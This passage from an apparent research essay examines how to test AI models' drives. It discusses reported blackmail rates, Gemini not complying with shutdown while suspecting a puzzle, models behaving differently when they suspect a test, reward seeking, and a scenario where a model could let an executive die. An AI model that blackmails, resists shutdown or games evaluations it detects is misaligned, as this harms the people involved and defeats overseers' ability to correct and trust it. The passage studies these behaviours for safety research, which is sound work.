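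The instruction to think about the question seems to have reduced blackmail by itself. The reported rates imply that the model blackmailed in about 80 of the runs where it gave an answer. Even if it had blackmailed in every remaining run, the total would be about 30 percent, far below the 86 and 96 percent in the scenarios without this instruction.

Suspicion of a test may also make a model less likely to comply with a shutdown. In Google DeepMind's environment, Gemini's output sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle it had to solve. This happened in 33 percent of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original instructions, and in 89 percent of the failures after an advance warning. Without the same figure for runs in which it complied, we can't tell whether the suspicion caused the failures. But suspicion gives a model a reason to avoid the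 shutdown if it predicts that the test rewards cleverness, or to comply if it predicts a reward for obedience.

A better experiment would control the model's belief by assigning different evidence to otherwise identical runs, and would separately vary the consequences of a good or bad result. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* distinguishes models that try to please a grader for its own sake from models that do so to achieve something later, and suggests that current reward seeking is closer to the first kind. Both kinds of model have a reason to notice a test, so comparing tests with real use would not separate them. Changing the link between the grade and its consequences could, for example by convincing the model that nobody will use the grade to train or deploy it. A model that wants the grade only for its consequences should then stop trying to please the grader.

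### Unknown goals and misread edits

With a trained model, the experimenter usually doesn't know the goal and has to compare several candidates. An edit helps distinguish them only if they predict different actions. Passing all four edits is therefore evidence for a drive only over the alternatives that the edits could have ruled out.

An unchanged response is also ambiguous, because the system may be following a cue, or it may not have noticed the edit, believed it or understood its consequences. Anthropic partly guarded against this in an extreme version of its scenario, in which a model could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert. It excluded any model that canceled more than 1 percent of alerts when it had no motive to harm him, because such a model had probably misunderstood the situation. Such a control shows that a model understands the original scenario, but not that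 it has noticed the edit.

Investigators can ask the model what has changed, but asking before it acts may alter what it does, as the instruction to think about evaluations apparently did. They could instead ask after it acts, or ask separate copies of the model that see the same scenario but don't have to act. If those copies can't say that the charger is disconnected, the model's trip to the charger reveals little about its drive. A correct answer is better evidence that the model received the information, but it doesn't show that the information affected its choice.
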